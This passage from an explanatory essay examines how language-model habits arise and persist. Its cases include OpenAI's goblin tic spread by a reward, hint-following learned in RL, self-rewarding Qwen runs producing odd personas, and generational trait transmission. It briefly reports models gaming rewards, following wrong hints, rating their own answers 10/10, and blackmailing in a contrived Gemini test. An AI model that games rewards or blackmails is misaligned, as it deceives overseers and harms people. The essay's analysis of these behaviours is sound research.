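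The two models' endpoints were on average 23.6% closer together after a shared debate than after separate self-play debates. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano ended 68% closer, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended 1.3% farther apart. Some of this closeness is unavoidable because participants in the same debate respond to the same arguments. Two separate debates on zoos can move on to different questions even if the same model writes both. Comparing how close two copies of a model end up in one self-play debate with how close copies end up in separate ones would measure this effect.

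To get a baseline for movement away from the line between the two self-play endpoints, Ko and Geiping replaced the mixed-debate endpoint with the same model's self-play endpoint from another topic. The baseline distance from the line was 0.752, compared with 0.817 for the actual mixed-debate endpoints, so ordinary variation between topics could account for most of the apparent movement.

Their measurements of style are better evidence that models influence each other. The language model GPT-OSS-20B scored the messages for traits such as flattery and comments on the conversation itself. In self-play, Claude Haiku scored highest for such comments at 0.33, followed by Qwen 3.5 at 0.12. Other models also made more of these comments when paired with Haiku than in self-play, and no other partner raised the trait as much. This comparison uses averages over whole debates and does not have the problem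 with $\alpha$. It may still show only the influence of a steady input, since a model that receives a comment on the conversation at every turn may simply be responding to it.

### Replacing the partner

In the mixed debates, a partner moves each model away from its usual behaviour, which is the first half of a perturbation test. The second half would be to remove that partner. GPT-4.1 nano could debate Haiku for ten turns, then debate a second copy of itself for another thirty. Control debates would use copies of GPT-4.1 nano throughout, and comparing two of them would show how much debates differ by chance.

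If the debate returned to GPT-4.1 nano's usual region as quickly after fifteen turns with Haiku as after two, a constant habit would be enough to explain the return. A slower return after fifteen turns would suggest that the recent messages matter. A return after two turns but not after fifteen would suggest a boundary between basins. In every run, Haiku's messages would have to leave the context, for example because the models saw only the last six turns.

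Korpman's result suggests a similar experiment for the bliss state. One could present the last few pages of a blissful monologue by Opus 4.5 as a conversation between two copies, and let the copies continue until those pages had left the context. If the copies stayed in the bliss state for hundreds of turns, that would show that the state can sustain itself in conversation, and that only 5% of conversations with ordinary openings reached it because it is hard to enter. If they soon drifted back to ordinary subjects, the monologue's instructions or format had probably been sustaining the state.

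## Recurring habits traced to training data and rewards

Finding where a habit came from does not show what sustains it while the model runs. Training sets the model's weights, and those weights could sustain the habit in several ways. Training gave some autoencoders attractors at their training images, but it could also give a chatbot a fixed tendency to use a certain word at the same rate whatever it has already written, which would not involve an attractor.

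### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked to include it in a check of verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

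With GPT-5.4 the creatures became even more common, especially among users who had selected an optional personality called "Nerdy". This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as the average response without it. That alone does not show that training caused the difference, because the Nerdy system prompt called for playful language and the people who chose the personality may have asked about different things.

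OpenAI then looked at reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. It compared answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't report the number of datasets, but the smallest number that gives this percentage is 21, with higher scores for those answers in 16. If the reward were equally likely to favour either kind of answer and the datasets were independent, 16 or more of 21 would favour the answers with those words about 1.3% of the time.

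The comparison holds the task constant but not the rest of the answer. Playful answers may score well because they are playful and also happen to mention goblins more often. Replacing "goblin" with another word in the same answers and scoring them again would show whether the word itself raised the score. This hardly matters for explaining how the habit began, because training makes the whole answer more likely, including the word "goblin".

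The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but OpenAI found that mentions of goblins rose during training by nearly the same proportion in answers with and without the prompt. It concluded that the habit had transferred from answers with the prompt to answers without it. A second, unnoticed reward that favoured creatures everywhere could also have caused both rises, and a training run without the Nerdy reward could rule that out.

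OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Some rewarded answers contain the tic, so the model produces it more often. Some of the model's answers then become examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce them and makes the tic more common still. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Further checks also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. This loop runs through training, so it could operate even if mentioning a goblin never made another mention more likely within a conversation.

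In mid-March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and creature mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. This is weak evidence about the reward, because retiring the personality removed a prompt but not the effects of training. If former Nerdy users had then seen goblins mentioned as often as everyone else did, ChatGPT's goblin mentions would have fallen by about two thirds. GPT-5.5 is more informative because it never launched with the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, so the habit did not depend on that prompt.

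GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but it gives no figures for a model trained afterwards. As a stopgap, it told GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool, not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026). The instruction is a steady input that works against the habit. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction, so anyone could have checked whether the goblins came back in the first reply, as they would if the habit were a constant bias.

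### How a reward spreads what it does not target

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, work out how RL can make a trait more common when the reward was never meant to encourage it. Let $s$ be 1 if an answer contains a goblin and 0 if it doesn't, and let $T$ be the average of $s$ over all the answers the model might give. One training step multiplies each answer's probability by some factor $\omega$. Probabilities add up to 1 before and after the step, so the average of $\omega$ is 1, and

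$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[s] = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. If 2% of answers contain a goblin and a training step makes those answers 10% more likely, the share rises to 2.2%. Twenty such steps bring it to about 13%. If no answer contains a goblin, the covariance is zero and the reward cannot increase the share. Traits measured from a model's activations need a second term in the equation, because the same text can get a different score after the weights change.

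Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model. They trained it on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from the user, and rewarded only correct answers. The hint was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. They then measured how much wrong hints changed the model's answers to 512 other questions. When the training hints had been right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint. When they had been right 10% or 25% of the time, or when training had included no hints, wrong hints had almost no effect by the end.

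The equation's estimate of the final change, averaged over three seeds, was within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition. But the equation is an identity that holds whatever caused the change, so the match mainly confirms that the sampling was adequate. The evidence about cause comes from comparing the conditions, which used the same underlying questions within each seed. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

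### Telling a trained habit from feedback

The simplest test for feedback compares the first reply of a fresh conversation with later ones. A habit that appears at full strength in the first reply needs no feedback between turns, because there are no earlier replies to build on. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) measures habits in first replies using 50 fixed prompts, such as a question about the model's favourite animal. It computes the probability that the reply opens with a given animal's name, and repeats the calculation throughout fine-tuning. Because the probability is computed directly from the model, it has no sampling noise and can reveal a habit too rare to show up in a few hundred replies.

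Growth over turns is harder to interpret. Suppose a reply has a 2% chance of containing a goblin if the previous reply had none, and a 20% chance if it had one. A goblin in one reply then makes a goblin in the next ten times as likely, but the overall rate rises only from 2% in the first reply to 2.4% in the long run. That rise could easily go unnoticed in a plot of goblins against turn number.

Comparing replies that come after the word "goblin" with replies that don't would show the tenfold difference, but it would also show a difference if some users were playing a fantasy game and the rest weren't. A better test would take real conversations that contain "goblin", replace the word with a neutral one in a copy of each, and let the model continue both versions. Any average difference beyond sampling variation would then come from the word. OpenAI's published figures pool first and later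 replies, so they are compatible with a constant bias, feedback, or both.

A behaviour can also grow during a conversation because of what the user sends. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds that role prompts can push AI chatbots out of...* describes simulated conversations in which Lu and colleagues tracked models' positions on the "assistant axis". These stayed stable during coding help but drifted steadily in conversations about philosophy or with emotionally vulnerable users. The weights were fixed in both cases, so training history alone could not predict whether the models would drift. The user's messages could explain the difference.

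To find which stage of training introduced a habit, researchers compare checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved before and after each stage. Outsiders can do this when a developer publishes the checkpoints. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) compared Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after an RL stage and did not find a reward-seeking effect that Apollo Research and OpenAI had reported.

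The difference between checkpoints before and after a training stage depends partly on the checkpoint the stage started from. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2 on the same answers with the same random rewards, and they changed in different ways. Random rewards are also a useful null model because they carry no information about the answers. If mentions of goblins had also increased under random rewards, the Nerdy reward's preferences would not have been needed to explain the increase.

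Removing the suspected data or reward and retraining is a stronger test, but a negative result can mislead. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied habits that Google's Gemini had picked up in supervised fine-tuning, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived scenario. For some small sets of prompts, the habits remained when the prompts were dropped from the training data, but disappeared when the prompts were kept and a different model wrote the answers. Perhaps the model learned a competing behaviour from the new answers, but could still learn the old one from the data left after the deletion. If a habit persists after filtering, that therefore doesn't rule out the filtered data as a cause or show that the habit sustains itself. The result also gives some reason to doubt that deleting creature words will be enough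 to remove the goblins.

### Sixty runs of one small model

Retraining a model from different random seeds shows how much of a habit comes from the data and reward, and how much from chance. According to The Decoder's *Why GPT-4o's "personality" can't be recreated*, an OpenAI developer known as Roon says that a model's personality can change with every training run, even if the dataset stays the same. He offers no measurements, but an experiment from October 2026 gives some idea of how large the differences can be.

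*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) reports 60 training runs of Qwen3.5-2B. The model answered prompts mostly about itself, such as questions on AI risk, its welfare and moral dilemmas. After each answer, a program asked the model what reward from 0 to 9 it wanted to give, without any criteria, and used that number as the reward. In half the runs the program simply asked for a grade, while in the other half it told the model that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself. Each run lasted 600 steps and used 2,400 prompts once each, with 16 answers per prompt.

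All the runs started with the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but each produced a somewhat different model. Some of these models claimed human-like feelings, one answered like a Party loyalist, and others wrote about bliss or produced hyphenated word salad. One rated its own answers a full "Band 10/10". The original model always identified itself as Qwen3.5 and denied having feelings, but many of the trained models claimed to be conscious. Zhong found that many also answered yes to any question, which explains some of those claims.

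Runs within each of the two groups could have diverged only through random variation, which the loop could easily amplify. If a slightly mystical answer happened to get a higher rating than neighbouring answers, training made mystical answers more likely and also changed the model that would give the next rating. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* describes the same hazard in models that learn reasoning from their own scores, where a confident mistake gets a good score and becomes more entrenched.

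The training method, GRPO, compares the answers to each prompt with one another and favours those that score above the group's average. If the model rates all 16 answers 9, none is above average, so the ratings don't change the weights. A run could therefore settle on any persona that always gives its own answers equal ratings, even if nothing had pushed the model towards that persona. If someone then changed the weights slightly and the ratings remained tied, nothing would reverse the change, much as a line attractor does not reverse a push along the line.

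The number of end states depends on how finely one sorts them. For 60 runs to have an even chance of ending in 60 distinct personas, there would have to be about 2,500 equally likely personas. If the runs were sorted only by whether the persona claims feelings, many would share the same end state. Zhong calls the work "mostly a toy project" and did not test most of the design choices. Repeating the runs with a frozen copy of the original model as the rater would show whether the variety of personas depends on self-reward or is ordinary variation in RL.

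One could also look for basins by starting ten new runs, each with a different seed, from the midpoint of an old run, step 300. If all ten ended in the old run's persona, while new runs from the original model still ended in different ones, the persona was already hard to escape by then. One could then change the step-300 weights by increasing amounts to find how large a change produces a different persona.

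### Settling in training and settling in use

An attractor of the training process is a different thing from an attractor of the trained model, because the two belong to different loops.

| Loop | State | One step | A push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Weights and the optimiser's stored values | One update of the weights | Change the weights, then resume training |
| Conversation | Text in the context | One reply | Edit or insert text |
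| Line of models | The latest model | Training the next model on its output | Alter one generation's data |

During a conversation, the weights are fixed and form part of the update rule. The same is true within a token in a looped transformer, where the state is the activations. Neither kind of attractor, in training or in the running network, implies the other. Suppose training adjusts the number $w$ in the single-unit network $x \to \tanh(wx)$. If every training run ends at $w = 0.5$, training has an attractor, but the trained unit decays to 0 from any start and can't store anything. If $w$ instead keeps moving between 2 and 3, training never settles, but the unit always has two attractors, near −1 and 1.

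Training often stops on a schedule, so the end of training does not show that a model's weights have converged. A trait can also level off while the weights keep changing. Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of another small Qwen model as it learned to solve maths problems. Most of the change in these features happened within about five updates, but accuracy continued to improve.

Zhong's personas appear in answers to separate test questions, without a long conversation to build them up, so they originate in the weights. The blissful personas differ in this way from the copies of Claude Opus 4, which usually took many turns to reach bliss. It is not yet known whether a persona also resists change during a conversation. The partner-replacement test suggested for GPT-4.1 nano would help to answer this, using plain replies in the original Qwen's style instead of Claude Haiku's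 messages.

The loops can also run at the same time. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) describes groups of three models whose conversations drifted towards similar content. To counter this, each model was trained by RL during the conversation, with a reward for moving away from recent messages. The conversations became more varied, and the words that still recurred differed between runs. Because the weights were changing along with the text, the system's state includes both, and perturbing only the text would test only part of it.

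OpenAI's goblin loop belongs in the last row of the table, since one model's answers helped train the next. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed such a loop for ten generations in three lines of models. The first model learned an owl-related trait from text about owls, and later generations learned only from numbers. The share of answers showing the trait fell from 55.6% in the first generation to 21.1% in the tenth, an average relative loss of about 10% per generation, with the steepest losses early on. The original model showed it in none of 300 answers. Ten generations are too few to tell whether the trait would eventually disappear or level off above zero.

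No reward favoured owls in that chain, whereas the Nerdy reward favoured goblins. A comparable test would remove the reward and train several generations of models, each on the previous generation's answers, with some lineages starting with many goblins and others with almost none. If both kinds of lineage ended at the same low rate, the reward had been producing the goblins, and reusing answers only slowed their disappearance. If the lineages that started with many goblins kept them while the others still had almost none, the training loop would have two basins of attraction, and goblins could persist in one of them long after OpenAI deleted the reward.
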